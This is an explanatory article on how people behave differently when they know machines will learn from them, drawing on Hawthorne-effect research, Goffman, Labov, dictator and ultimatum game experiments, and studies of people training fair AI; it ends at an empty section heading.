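# Behavior Recorded Unknowingly and Behavior Performed for Machine Learners

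## What is the difference between unwitting and performed behavior?

Many machine-learning systems learn from records of what people have done. Engineers can teach a self-driving car from recordings of human driving. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to write by predicting text, much of which people wrote for each other before they had heard of such programs. People also write some text with these programs in mind. Companies pay workers to write good answers for a chatbot to imitate, and some bloggers now write partly in the hope that future models will absorb their opinions.

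An *unwitting record* is text or other behavior whose producer did not expect a machine to learn from it. A *performed demonstration* is behavior that someone produces knowing that a machine will learn from it, and at least partly for that purpose. The difference matters to anyone who hopes machines will learn human values from human behavior, because people may act differently than they ordinarily do when they are showing a machine how to behave.

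A machine might pick up a *norm*, a rule of conduct. People state norms when they say what one ought to do and enact norms when they follow them in their choices, and they can sincerely state norms that they regularly break. Experimenters can ask about stated norms directly. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), an experiment with economic games, participants judged whether each possible choice was socially appropriate, defined in the instructions as what most people agree is correct or ethical. These answers don't show what the same participants would do with the money.

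### Recording, audience and intent

The contrast between unwitting and performed behavior conflates three questions about the person behind the data: whether she knows that something is recording her, whom she is addressing, and whether she wants to change what the learner does. The answer to one is a less reliable guide to the others than one might expect.

A person typing a search query addresses a machine, but usually gives no thought to the log and has no wish to teach anybody anything. Researchers value search logs for this reason. Matthew Salganik's textbook on social research, *Bit by Bit*, in its section *Nonreactive*, cites work by Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, who used searches containing racist terms to measure racial animus in different regions of the United States, which is hard to measure with surveys. Search logs mostly avoid what Salganik calls *reactivity*, where people change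 their behavior because they know that researchers are observing them. Others call it the Hawthorne effect or an *observation effect*.

People can behave differently toward an AI even when they aren't teaching it. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), people played economic games in which an AI sometimes decided on behalf of the other person. One was the ultimatum game, where a proposer suggests how to split some money and the responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers offered less when they knew that an AI would respond. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated their concern for equality at 2.98 when the AI decided and 3.26 when a human did. The comparison does not test whether people act differently when a machine is learning from them. When participants did not know whether they faced an AI or a human, they behaved much as they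 did toward humans. This suggests that a writer unsure whether machines are reading will keep writing for people, though the evidence is only suggestive because it comes from games played for money.

People can also know that a machine will learn from their behavior and not care. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* points out that chatbots learn partly from the internet, so anyone who posts publicly is already writing for them. Plenty of people know this by now and still post for other reasons, such as to argue about football. Their posts fit neither definition. They are not unwitting, because the writers expect a machine to learn from them, but they are not performed demonstrations either, because the writers aren't trying to teach it. Nobody can identify these posts from the text alone.

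Some writers openly try to influence both human readers and the models that learn from their text. In *Public Blog Posts Are Training Data*, the blogger kody-w (2026) tells other developers that opting out mostly fails and advises them to write more, and more deliberately. kody-w also predicts that the post will be training data by 2027, and hopes that future models will then recognize the view it argues for.

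Experiments do not always separate knowledge from intention. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports that people changed their choices in the ultimatum game when they learned that the choices would train an AI. But according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers did not ask about motives, and Kool acknowledged that the experiment may simply have brought out an existing tendency to reject unfair offers.

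### Performing for people

Web text from before chatbots is unwitting only in that its writers did not know machines would learn from it. They knew people would read it, and they wrote with those readers in mind.

In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1956) described ordinary social life as a series of performances. He argued that a person's behavior in front of others tends to display the official values of his society, "more so, in fact, than does his behaviour as a whole." Some American housewives he describes left *The Saturday Evening Post* on the living-room table and kept *True Romance* in the bedroom. Performances can also be unflattering. Goffman tells of junk dealers who encouraged the belief that junk was worthless and its dealers pitiable, and of Shetlanders who left their cottages shabby because they feared the laird would raise the rent.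 People therefore display what serves them before a particular audience, which is often virtue and sometimes poverty. Goffman says his illustrations range from solid research to colorful memoirs, so they are better evidence that the tendency exists than of how strong it is.

The linguist Allan Bell gave a more exact account in *Language style as audience design* (1984). He argued that speakers fit their style to their hearers, and that some hearers influence it more than others. An *addressee* is someone the speaker knows is present, accepts as part of the conversation and speaks to. An *auditor* is also part of the conversation but is not spoken to directly. An *overhearer* is a bystander the speaker knows about, and an *eavesdropper* is a listener the speaker doesn't know about. Bell predicted that influence on style shrinks with each role in this order, and that eavesdroppers, by definition,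 have none. Absent people can also influence style if they form a group the speaker wants to identify with.

Some of Bell's best evidence comes from New Zealand radio, where one newscaster might read the news for different stations from the same studios on the same day. Newscasters' styles differed consistently between stations. The speaker, task and building stayed the same while the audience changed. Bell also reproduces measurements from a Cardiff travel agency, where an assistant's pronunciation of *t* between vowels shifted toward that of each class of client.

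In Bell's terms, a program that collected forum posts in 2012 was an eavesdropper. For a writer in 2026 who knows about such programs, they are at least overhearers, and for kody-w they are close to addressees. If Bell's ranking applied to machine readers, writers would change their writing a little when they knew about them and more when they deliberately addressed them. This is a conjecture, because Bell's evidence concerns how people talk in front of other people, not which values they put into a blog post.

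Online writers also cannot see who is reading. Marwick and boyd (2010), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, asked Twitter users whom they imagined as their readers and got 226 responses from 181 people. Some named friends or fans, some described an ideal reader much like themselves, and some insisted that they wrote only for themselves. The sample was not meant to be representative. Marwick and boyd also observe that people keep many topics off Twitter because it is public, whereas email is usually private. Similarly, *Bit by Bit* describes an interviewee who had problems like anyone else but didn't post them on Facebook. A model trained on public pages learns from what people were willing to make public.

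### One wallet, five answers

Suppose someone asks, "You find a wallet in the street with an ID card and $80 in it. What do you do?" The five answers discussed here are invented, but each represents a real kind of text.

| Answer | Did the producer expect a machine to learn from it? | Whom does it address? | Who, if anyone, wants to shape the learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private message | No | A friend | Nobody |
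| Forum post, 2012 | No | Strangers on the forum | Nobody |
| Blog post, 2026 | Yes | Human readers and models | The blogger |
| Paid demonstration | Yes | An imagined user | The company, through the demonstrator |
| Model-generated answer | No human author | Whoever the prompt describes | The developer who ordered it |

In the private message, a man tells a friend that he kept the cash, dropped the wallet in a mailbox and feels rotten about it. Of the five, this is the best evidence of conduct, because he has nothing obvious to gain by confessing. It also implies a norm, since his guilt makes sense only if he thinks he should have returned the money. But he could still be performing for his friend. Goffman quotes William James on the youth who is demure before his parents and swears like a pirate among his tough friends, and a man with friends like that might invent the theft to impress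 them.

A forum poster writes that she drove across town to return a wallet and refused the reward. Her story may be true, but her post is more reliable evidence of what she expects other forum members to admire. Members who kept the money also have less reason to reply. Counting such posts would therefore be a poor way to estimate how many people return wallets, but a fairly good way to learn what forum members praise, which is also information about values.

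The 2026 blogger argues that decent people return every dollar and that an AI adviser should tell its users to do the same. Her argument is direct evidence of what she wants a learner to value, but weak evidence of what she does when she finds a wallet. It may also leave out things she cares about. Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* separates basic ideas about freedom and fairness from the personal values people build on them, and its author is uneasy about imposing those personal values on anyone. A writer who shared that unease would hold back some of her own values because she took the machine audience seriously.

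The paid demonstrator writes that someone who finds a wallet should check the ID for the owner's name, contact the owner or give the wallet to the police, and leave the cash alone. She has guidelines to follow and perhaps a reviewer who can reject her work. Her answer mostly shows the company's norm and how she understood it, and she could have written it even if she had kept the cash from a wallet she found last week. Her own values can still show where the guidelines leave her a choice, such as whether to add a short lecture on honesty.

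The model produces a thousand variations on the demonstrator's answer, but no person wrote them, so they can't be compared with how their writer behaves outside the text. Any norm in the answers came from earlier training data, the developer's prompt, and any filter the developer applied afterwards. If the filter discards every answer in which someone keeps the money, a 100% return rate in the finished data is a result of the filter.

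The five answers are all text about returning a wallet, not the act itself. Text gives its readers reports of how people behave and rules for how they should. The only behavior readers observe directly is the writing, in which a person may follow norms of candor, tact or boastfulness without stating them.

### Where each answer enters training

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In *pretraining*, the model reads a vast body of text and predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. If p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, training adjusts the model to minimize the sum of −log p over all the text. The result is a *base model*. The text includes forum and blog posts, but a private message generally gets in only if someone publishes or leaks it. Training rewards the model for predicting all of this text, so a good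 base model continues an earnest forum thread with the drive across town, and may continue a late-night chat between friends with the confession.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers continue training the model on example prompts paired with responses to imitate. They commonly use the same training formula as before but apply it only to the responses. A demonstrator writes these responses or a model generates them, all in the voice of one speaker, the assistant. In *preference training*, which comes next, a person or another model judges which of two responses is better, and developers adjust the chatbot toward the preferred kind. A human rater judges text instead of writing it, and the answer she prefers may differ from both what she would write and what she would do.

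Writers who hope to influence models disagree about how much of their work survives these later stages. Astral Codex Ten expects companies to impose neutrality on a subject as sensitive as religion, whatever the web contains, and adds that even if a model did just average its sources, one essay would have very little effect. The blogger Sean Goedecke is more hopeful because people discuss a popular post in many other places, so its ideas end up over-represented in the data. Both can be right, since repetition can spread a handy term for a kind of office work, which no company has a reason to train away, more easily than a position on God. It is harder to tell which stage taught a chatbot to recommend returning a lost wallet, because much public text and presumably every company's guidelines favor doing so.

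Some writing for machines changes a model's answers without training the model. *AI Is Part of Your Online Audience* gives the example of documentation for a software library too new to be in any pretraining data, which a model with web search can still find and use.

### Clearer conduct and better-looking conduct

A demonstration can differ from ordinary conduct and still be faithful to the demonstrator's values. Someone who always returns wallets might teach a child or a robot to do the same by holding up the ID card, reading out the name and counting the money aloud before handing the wallet over. She would skip these steps if she were alone, but she adds them here to make the same aim easier to see. This is called a *pedagogic demonstration*. A learner that knows it is being taught can learn more from the slow version than from the quick one, and formal models of teaching explain precisely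 why.

In an *idealized demonstration*, a person acts on a different aim from the one he would normally have. For example, a man who would keep the cash shows the learner how to return it, because he wants the learner to behave better than he does. He isn't necessarily lying, or even aware of the difference.

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found a gap between how people drive and how they want an autonomous car to drive. Fifteen students drove a simulator through 14 traffic situations, with instructions to drive as they would on real roads. In a later session, they rode in simulated autonomous cars that drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and, without their knowing it, their own. The researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks so that participants wouldn't recognize their own drives. Participants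 tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own, and tended to believe that the style they preferred was their own.

Part of the gap may arise because riding feels different from driving, which is why Basu and colleagues expected a difference. The participants drove and later gave ratings, but none of them tried to teach a car, so the experiment does not show how they would have driven to teach one. Basu and colleagues suspected that people might be unable to demonstrate the driving style they want, even if they tried.

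The researchers could find the gap only because they had a record of how each person drove and a rating of how that same person wanted to be driven. A company that commissions an answer about a lost wallet does not normally know what the demonstrator did with the last wallet she found, so it cannot tell whether she made her ordinary conduct clearer or replaced it with something better.

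## How much do people change when they know they are being observed?

Researchers have rarely recorded how people behave both with and without an AI in training observing them. They have done so with human observers in factories, in hospital corridors and at Las Vegas bus stops. The people in these studies weren't trying to teach anyone, so the changes in their behavior reflect awareness of an observer rather than a wish to set an example.

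### The Hawthorne factory

The Hawthorne effect is named after the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric factory near Chicago that made telephone equipment. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers varied the artificial light in rooms where women assembled relays and wound coils of wire, and recorded how much the women produced. Textbooks later repeated a version in which output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the women were responding to the attention.

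Nobody had formally analyzed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and most scholars believed the data no longer existed. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, report finding the records in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. The experimenters always introduced new lighting on a Monday, and output jumped on those Mondays. But it jumped just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because the women produced very little on Saturdays.

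The first year of data resembles the famous story. Output in all three workrooms climbed to about 10% above its starting level, then fell when the experiments paused for the summer. In the second year, the engineers changed the lights in only one room, but output also rose in the other two. Output fell in all three again the next summer, which suggests that the women simply worked more slowly in summer.

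After adjusting for light, weather and long-term trends, Levitt and List estimated that output was 3–4% higher while experiments were under way than before they began. This difference disappeared when they added finer controls for room, month and year. Those controls would reveal a sudden change when an experiment started or stopped but could hide a gradual one, so the question remains open. They also reasoned that if the women were reacting to the engineers, they would respond more to the lamps, which the engineers controlled, than to daylight. The data weakly supported this, but a typical change in artificial light raised output by less than 1%.

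### Why there is no single effect size

*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 studies designed to measure the effect, all but one in the health sciences. Twelve found a statistically significant effect on at least one outcome, five clearly found none, and two were probably too small to detect one.

Fourteen of the studies measured whether or not people did something, so the reviewers could combine their results into an *odds ratio*. The odds of an action are the probability that a person does it divided by the probability that she doesn't. Across the 14 studies, taking part in research multiplied the odds by 1.17, which would raise a behavior from 50% of people to about 54%. In the five randomized trials, the most reliable design, the ratio was 1.06, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.14, which includes no effect. The ratio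 was 1.21 in studies where people knew that someone was watching or studying them, and 1.07 in studies where they only answered questions about their behavior.

The reviewers warn against treating any of these figures as the size of the Hawthorne effect, because the studies measured different things. In one, researchers asked voters questions before an election and then checked whether they voted. In others, an observer watched doctors and nurses at work. The usual explanation is that people guess what researchers expect and conform to it, but this fits many of the studies that found no effect about as well as those that found one. A questionnaire may also make someone think about a medical test for the first time, and she might then take it without caring what the researcher thinks. In *Research participation effects* (2014), McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne proposed studying a broader range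 of effects that taking part in research can have.

Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) began their review, *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, after a trial of posters and pamphlets about flu vaccination. Vaccination rose both among patients who were supposed to see the posters and among those who weren't, while public health data showed a decline. The researchers suspected a Hawthorne effect, but found that the literature defined it unclearly or not at all.

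### Postcards and hospital auditors

An electricity experiment by Schwartz and colleagues (2013) came close to isolating the effect of knowing that one is in a study. They sent five postcards to a random sample of customers, first telling them that they were part of a study of household electricity use and then reminding them. These customers cut their monthly use by 2.7%, according to *Hawthorne Effect with Transient Behavioral and Biochemical Changes*, and the saving vanished when the postcards stopped. In a follow-up survey, people reported that the study had made them more aware of their electricity use. A customer might therefore have switched off a lamp because the postcard made her think of it, not because she wanted to impress anyone. The 2.7% includes both influences, since the same postcards told customers they were being studied and drew their attention to electricity.

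*Hawthorne Effect with Transient Behavioral and Biochemical Changes* describes a similar change in a sleep trial. Obese adults who habitually slept too little began to sleep better after screening but before researchers assigned them to a treatment. Some of the improvement may be a statistical artifact, since people selected for unusually short sleep tend to sleep longer when measured again.

The effects are larger in hospitals, and the comparison is better. Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used an electronic system that logged every use of soap and hand rub in two hospital units for eight months. The system also tracked the hospital's hand-hygiene auditors. Staff used each dispenser within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour on average, up from 1.07 times an hour for the same dispensers during the previous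 week. While the auditors were present, staff used each dispenser out of their sight 1.48 times an hour.

The rate was still 1.50 in the few minutes before auditors arrived, which suggests that the increase did not come from auditors choosing to visit at busy times. The rate also did not change significantly inside patient rooms, where auditors could not see. If seeing an auditor only reminded staff to clean their hands, a nurse who saw one in the corridor should also have cleaned her hands more often inside the room a few steps later. Staff were therefore probably responding to being watched.

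*Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) compared mornings when a trained student openly observed staff in a German intensive care unit with mornings when nobody did. The student found that staff cleaned their hands on 70% of the occasions when guidelines required it. The researchers used dispenser records to reduce this rate by 24%, which gave an estimate of about 53% for ordinary mornings. That estimate may be too high, because the records they report show 3.9 dispenser uses per patient per hour with the student there and 2.6 without. This is a drop of a third, which would imply a rate of about 47%.

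*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports a similar gap at a hospital in São Paulo. Compliance was 65–71% when a human observer was present, depending on whether the observer or the electronic system counted, and 40% when the system recorded alone. However, the system ran day and night, so differences between shifts may explain part of the gap.

### Giving money away without knowing it is an experiment

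Generosity toward strangers is closer to what most people mean by values than hand hygiene, which is a professional duty with a written rule. Economists often measure generosity with the *dictator game*, in which one person, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much of it to give to someone else, who has no say. In laboratory versions, almost two-thirds of dictators give something and the average gift is about 28% of the money, according to the blog post *Winking and Mizer (2013) on a Field Experiment with the Dictator Game* (2016).

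Nearly all of these dictators knew they were in an experiment. In *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, Rob Kurzban describes how odd their situation is. A participant who wants to keep everything has to travel to a laboratory, read instructions and then do nothing. He may give a little just because the experimenter has provided nothing else for him to do.

Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (2013) therefore ran the game on people who didn't know they were playing. At a Las Vegas bus stop, an actor stood near a person waiting alone, then turned away to take a phone call. A second actor hurried past, pretended to find $20 in casino chips in his pocket, said he was late for the airport and offered the chips to the person waiting. Casino chips have little value outside Las Vegas, which made the story plausible. In another version, the second actor added that the person could split the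 chips with the man on the phone. The first actor then wandered back, and the person had about 30 seconds to share before the researchers revealed themselves. None of the 60 people in these two versions gave away any chips.

Winking and Mizer also asked people at the same bus stops to take part in an open experiment. According to the procedure quoted in the discussion thread *Are all dictator game results artifacts*, each participant received $20 in real chips, some fake chips and two envelopes marked "KEEP" and "GIVE". While the researcher's back was turned, the participant divided the real chips between the envelopes and added fake ones so that both felt about the same. Someone else would later record the contents of the "GIVE" envelope and hand them to a random person at a bus stop. Most people gave something. Kurzban concludes that, measured this way, all of the giving in dictator games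 comes from people knowing they are in an experiment, though he warns against making too much of a single study.

But the open experiment changed how people gave as well as what they knew. Its participants could give by dropping chips into an envelope, while unwitting participants had to approach a stranger who knew nothing about the windfall and explain why they were offering him money. Two readers raised versions of this objection in comments under Decision Science News' *Kurzban*. Guido Biele pointed out that laboratory games explicitly introduce the other person. Rory Sutherland pointed out that walking up to strangers in Las Vegas and giving them money is embarrassing and likely to arouse suspicion.

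In *From the Lab to the Field*, Stoop (2012) kept the task almost identical and got a very different result. He put transparent envelopes in mailboxes in the Dutch city of Tilburg, as if the postal service had misdelivered them. Each contained two €5 notes and a card thanking a university volunteer, whose address was on the front. Three other groups received similar envelopes and knew they were in a study: students in a laboratory, residents in a laboratory, and residents who took the envelope and instructions home. Participants in every group had to post or deliver the envelope themselves.

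Each group had 40 people. Envelopes with money in them came back from 23 students, 17 residents in the laboratory, 16 residents at home and 20 residents who did not know about the study. The last two groups give the cleanest comparison, because both decided at home. The unwitting group returned slightly more envelopes, but the samples are small. By a standard calculation, the counts are compatible with anything from awareness lowering the return rate by about 32 percentage points to raising it by about 12. That range allows for a moderate observation effect, but not one as large as in Las Vegas, where giving went from nobody to most people.

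Stoop offers several reasons why his results might differ from those of earlier studies that found an effect. One is that he had promised participants that nobody could link an envelope to the person who received it, so they may have acted as though there were no experimenter. But the open experiment in Las Vegas offered similar anonymity, and most people still gave. The character of the city can't explain the conflict either, because Winking and Mizer recruited people for both kinds of experiment at the same bus stops.

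Effort explains more, because returning the money in Tilburg took the same trouble whether or not people knew about the study, whereas the open experiment in Las Vegas made giving easier. But inconvenience alone need not eliminate generosity. Of the 20 residents who returned the envelope without knowing about the study, 11 took it to the volunteer's address in person.

Ownership is probably the most important difference. The chips belonged to the person who had just received them, while the cash in Tilburg belonged to someone else, so a resident who kept it broke a familiar rule about other people's property. No comparable rule requires people to share a gift with someone nearby, but the envelope marked "GIVE" in Las Vegas suggested one. If this is right, observation changes behavior little when people already know which rule applies, and much more when the study itself suggests what a decent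 person would do. Neither experiment varied ownership and awareness separately, so this remains an interpretation.

Winking (2014), *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, later tested whether dictators care that the recipient will learn what they did. Online, 383 people divided $1 with a stranger. They gave 19.3 cents on average when the recipient would hear about the game and 13.5 cents when any gift would arrive as an unexplained bonus, but the difference could be due to chance. In another condition, the recipient would hear about the game only if the dictator gave nothing. There, 34% gave nothing, compared with 49% in the ordinary game, and 16% gave exactly 5 cents, the minimum gift, compared with 5%. It seems that roughly one person in ten gave 5 cents so that the recipient wouldn't learn they had kept the rest. All of the dictators still knew they were in an experiment, so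 the results can't show what they would have done in private.

Even a very public audience does not make everyone generous. For *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017), researchers filmed shoppers playing the dictator game in a mall, with permission to show the videos on the internet. The shoppers gave a lot compared with participants in other experiments, and some gave everything, but others kept all of the money.

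### The observer's paradox

Linguists face the same problem when they study everyday speech. They want to know how people talk when nobody is systematically observing them, but they can only find out by observing systematically. William Labov called this the *observer's paradox* in *Sociolinguistic Patterns* (1972). People in an interview tend to speak carefully and use more of the pronunciations they consider correct.

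One solution is to hide the study. In 1962, Labov went into three New York department stores and asked employees where to find something he knew was on the fourth floor. He listened for the *r* sounds in "fourth floor" and wrote down what he heard once he was out of sight. At expensive Saks, 62% of employees pronounced at least some of the *r*s, compared with 51% at Macy's and 20% at the discount store S. Klein. Labov also pretended not to hear the first answer, which made the employees repeat it more carefully. This let him compare casual and careful speech from the same person without that person knowing a linguist was studying either.

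Recorded interviews require other methods, because the speaker can see the microphone. Labov asked people whether they had ever been in serious danger of being killed, because someone reliving a car crash pays less attention to her pronunciation. Labov and his colleagues also recorded groups of friends, who cared more about each other's reactions than the linguist's. This fits Allan Bell's ranking, in which the person a speaker addresses influences her more than a bystander does. By the same reasoning, friends arguing on a forum may write fairly naturally even when they all know that an AI company will collect what they write.

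A linguist using these methods can hear speech become more casual but can't check whether it has become fully natural, because that would require a recording the speaker didn't know about. This kind of check is easier for hand hygiene, because electronic dispensers keep recording after the auditor leaves.

### Does the effect wear off?

People might get used to an observer who stays long enough. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, by an international task force, lists such habituation among the ways to limit the Hawthorne effect, but there is little direct evidence for it. Most studies that report a short-lived effect found that it ended after the observer left, not that it faded while the observer was still there. In the German intensive care unit, hand hygiene returned to its usual level immediately after each session. Vaisman, Bannerman and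 Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, likewise found that the effect of auditors on hospital wards was limited in duration and varied with time and the auditors' location.

The effect of being observed can also grow at first. For *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, researchers gave their hospital observers a cover story and limited each session to 15 minutes, because earlier work had found that hand hygiene tended to improve after about that long. Staff presumably needed some time to work out why the observer was there.

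The dispensers are better evidence about people who live with permanent recording. The German staff had used them for six months before measurements began. They presumably knew that the dispensers counted each use, since the hospital had replaced all of the old ones and gave staff feedback on how much sanitizer they used. They still cleaned their hands much less often when the student was away. The researchers don't report how often staff cleaned their hands unobserved before the new dispensers arrived, so it is unclear whether the staff got used to the recording or never minded it. The researchers also collected no data that could identify individual staff, who might pay more attention to the dispensers if their managers could see each person's use.

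The same may be true of people whose searches, messages or driving a company records all day. A privacy notice they accepted years ago probably has little effect on what they do, but a fresh reminder that someone will read the log could change it a good deal. A continuous record might therefore contain mostly ordinary behavior, with short stretches of more careful behavior soon after people think about who is collecting it. Engineers who want to learn from ordinary behavior would benefit from keeping track of those reminders.

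### Which norms does observation inflate?

Observation seems to most affect how people follow rules that they accept but often neglect. According to the task force, three things increase the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene: many opportunities to observe it, low initial compliance, and a rule that is easy to follow. A nurse who notices an auditor can comply at once by pressing a lever. Rahe and colleagues conclude that the German staff knew exactly what to do, did it while the student was there and then stopped.

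The staff used about as much sanitizer per cleaning with the student present (an average of 2.91 milliliters) as without (2.81), and the difference could easily be chance. Rahe and colleagues suggest that the right amount takes less than a second to dispense, so the staff had little to gain by using less. Another possible reason is that the student wasn't recording the amount, only whether they cleaned their hands.

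A model trained only on the observed mornings would therefore learn the right amount of sanitizer but overestimate how often nurses use it. It would also learn that nurses accept the rule, but not how often they put other duties first when they are busy and nobody is checking.

Engineers could not reliably correct such data by subtracting a fixed amount, because the size of the effect depends on who is watching. The student in Germany recorded 70% compliance, but a well-known hygiene specialist had consistently recorded 80–85% in the same unit over the years. Even a correct average would not show which people are the most generous. In *Collective Action in Action*, Gurven and Winking compared how Tsimane villagers in Bolivia behaved in economic games with how they behaved in everyday life, including how they shared food and what they contributed to a feast. The villagers who gave more in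 the games did not reliably give more in everyday life.

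## What do people change when they know their choices will train an AI?

A nurse who cleans her hands because an auditor is nearby is responding to being watched. People who know that an AI will learn from their choices have a reason to change them even if they don't care who is watching, because they can influence what it learns. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, have tested whether people act on this reason.

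All of their experiments use the ultimatum game, where the responder can accept the proposer's split or leave both players with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total. One prominent explanation is that low offers make them angry enough to pay to punish the proposer. Because rejecting an offer costs the responder money, the game is a better test of the norms people act on than a questionnaire, where praising fairness costs nothing.

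### Turning down money to train an AI

In the first experiment of *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited people online and randomly assigned 110 to train an AI and 103 to a control group. Everyone played 24 rounds as the responder. In each round, a proposer with $10 to split offered the participant $1 to $6. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair and $4 to $6 as fair.

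The training group was told that their responses would train an AI, which they would face in a follow-up session within the next few weeks. In every round, they saw a reminder consisting of a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The control group was also told about a follow-up session, but not about training.

The training group rejected more unfair offers than the control group, while both groups accepted fair offers at about the same rate. The difference for unfair offers, calculated from the published test statistics, was about 0.36 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much acceptance rates varied between participants. The effect is modest but large enough to matter to an engineer who wants to know what people will tolerate.

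Participants gave up little money by rejecting unfair offers. At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it. Rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents, and only if that round was picked. If each offer appeared equally often, someone who rejected all 12 unfair offers lost about 5 cents on average. The follow-up session paid 15% instead of 5%, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 could earn the participant an extra 45 cents. Even a selfish participant might therefore have rejected unfair offers to train the AI.

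Treiman and colleagues designed the second experiment to separate selfishness from fairness. They told 127 people that they would face the AI they trained and 107 people that only other participants would face it. Another 101 people served as a control group. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and did not differ significantly from each other.

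This time, the training groups also accepted fewer of the offers the researchers had classed as fair. The difference came mainly from $4 offers, which leave the proposer with $6. People training an AI may have insisted on a more even split than they normally would. But the groups did not differ on $4 offers in the first experiment, so it is unclear how reliable this stricter standard is.

### Does it matter who will meet the AI?

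Treiman and colleagues concluded that people are intrinsically motivated to make AI fair, even when only others will benefit. They also considered that participants might have trained a fair AI for strangers in the hope that strangers were doing the same for them.

A further version of the experiment makes this less likely. According to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the early work, the researchers told some participants that nobody in the study would encounter the AI after they had trained it. The results were again very similar, though these participants had neither a favor to return nor a future player to protect. Some may have imagined the AI dealing with people outside the study, but otherwise their behavior is hard to explain as concern for the people it would affect. Thinking about training may have led them to apply the rule they considered right, whether or not anyone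 would benefit. This resembles Kool's suggestion that the experiments brought out an existing tendency to reject unfair offers.

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) tested the effect of consequences more directly. In 161 pairs of participants, mostly students in Frankfurt, one person played the dictator and made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points worth real money. A machine-learning program then used these choices to predict what the dictator would choose in a new game, and the researchers paid both players according to the prediction. All the dictators knew this in advance, so the experiment can show whether people care whom the AI will affect, but not how they change when they learn that they are training one.

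In the informative games, one option was better for the dictator and the other was better for the partner. Dictators chose the selfish option 66% of the time when the program would decide only for their own pair, and 68% of the time when their choices would also train a program that decided for a future pair. With 34 dictators in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a 10-point fall in selfishness to a 14-point rise, but there is no evidence that dictators were trying to protect the future pair.

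Dictators in another group, who would also receive half of whatever the program gave the future dictator, chose the selfish option 73% of the time. The only large change was a drop in selfish choices to 48%, when the researchers added a 50% chance that each dictator would instead receive half of what the future *receiver* got.

Self-interest explains some of this fall, since a generous program might now pay the dictator more. To estimate how much, Klockmann and colleagues assumed that a dictator maximizes a weighted average of the two payoffs, (1 − *w*) × (dictator's payoff) + *w* × (partner's payoff). A purely selfish dictator has a *w* of 0, and they calculated that the chance of swapped payoffs alone would raise it to 0.1. The estimated *w* rose by 0.16 in choices where the dictator had more than the partner, and by 0.29 where the dictator had less. Both increases are larger than 0.1,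 so financial self-interest doesn't seem to explain the whole change.

Klockmann and colleagues compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose a society's rules without knowing what position they will have in it. They also ran a version in which dictators might swap payoffs with their own partners, but their choices did not affect a future pair. The selfish share in that version was 58%. The gap between 58% and 48% is the best evidence that the dictators cared about future people at all, but it is weak given the number of comparisons the researchers made.

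One explanation may reconcile the two sets of experiments. A responder in the ultimatum game is the one who suffers from an unfair proposer, so she can easily picture how a stingy AI would affect the next responder. A dictator is in the stronger position and may not think about the weaker one until he might end up in it. If this is right, people who train an AI will tend to teach it to treat people in their own position well. Neither set of experiments tested this, because each put everyone who trained an AI in the same role.

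### Was it the webcam?

The control group in the 2023 study never saw the webcam picture, so the difference between the groups combines the effect of knowing that an AI will learn with the effect of a hint that someone is watching. Studies of hand hygiene show that people can change their behavior a great deal just because someone is watching.

In work published in 2024, Treiman and colleagues checked whether the webcam icon caused this behavior. They removed the icon from the training group's screen, and participants still gave up money to make the AI fairer, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, a reprinted newspaper report. The article doesn't say whether they gave up less than before, so the icon may have contributed, but it can't have been the only cause.

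Other research also suggests that pictures of this kind have little influence. *Revisiting the Watching-Eyes Effect in the Ultimatum Game* (2026) reports an online experiment in which pictures of eyes had no significant effect on what proposers offered or how often responders rejected unequal splits. The researchers suggest that the pictures may be too weak to make people feel observed when a task is anonymous and has few social consequences. A webcam icon is a little different, because a participant might think her own camera is on.

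Participants are still observed without the icon, since an AI can't learn from a choice without some record of it. The control group presumably also knew that researchers would record their choices, but nothing reminded them of it every round. A cleaner test would include a group who know that an AI will record their choices but never learn from them. If this group rejected as many unfair offers as the people training an AI, awareness of the record would be enough to explain the effect.

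Involving a machine doesn't generally make people behave better. Treiman and colleagues cite an experiment by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal in which people were more likely to cheat on a coin-tossing task when they reported the result to a machine rather than a person. So Treiman's participants probably became stricter about fairness for a reason related to the training itself.

### The change outlasted the training

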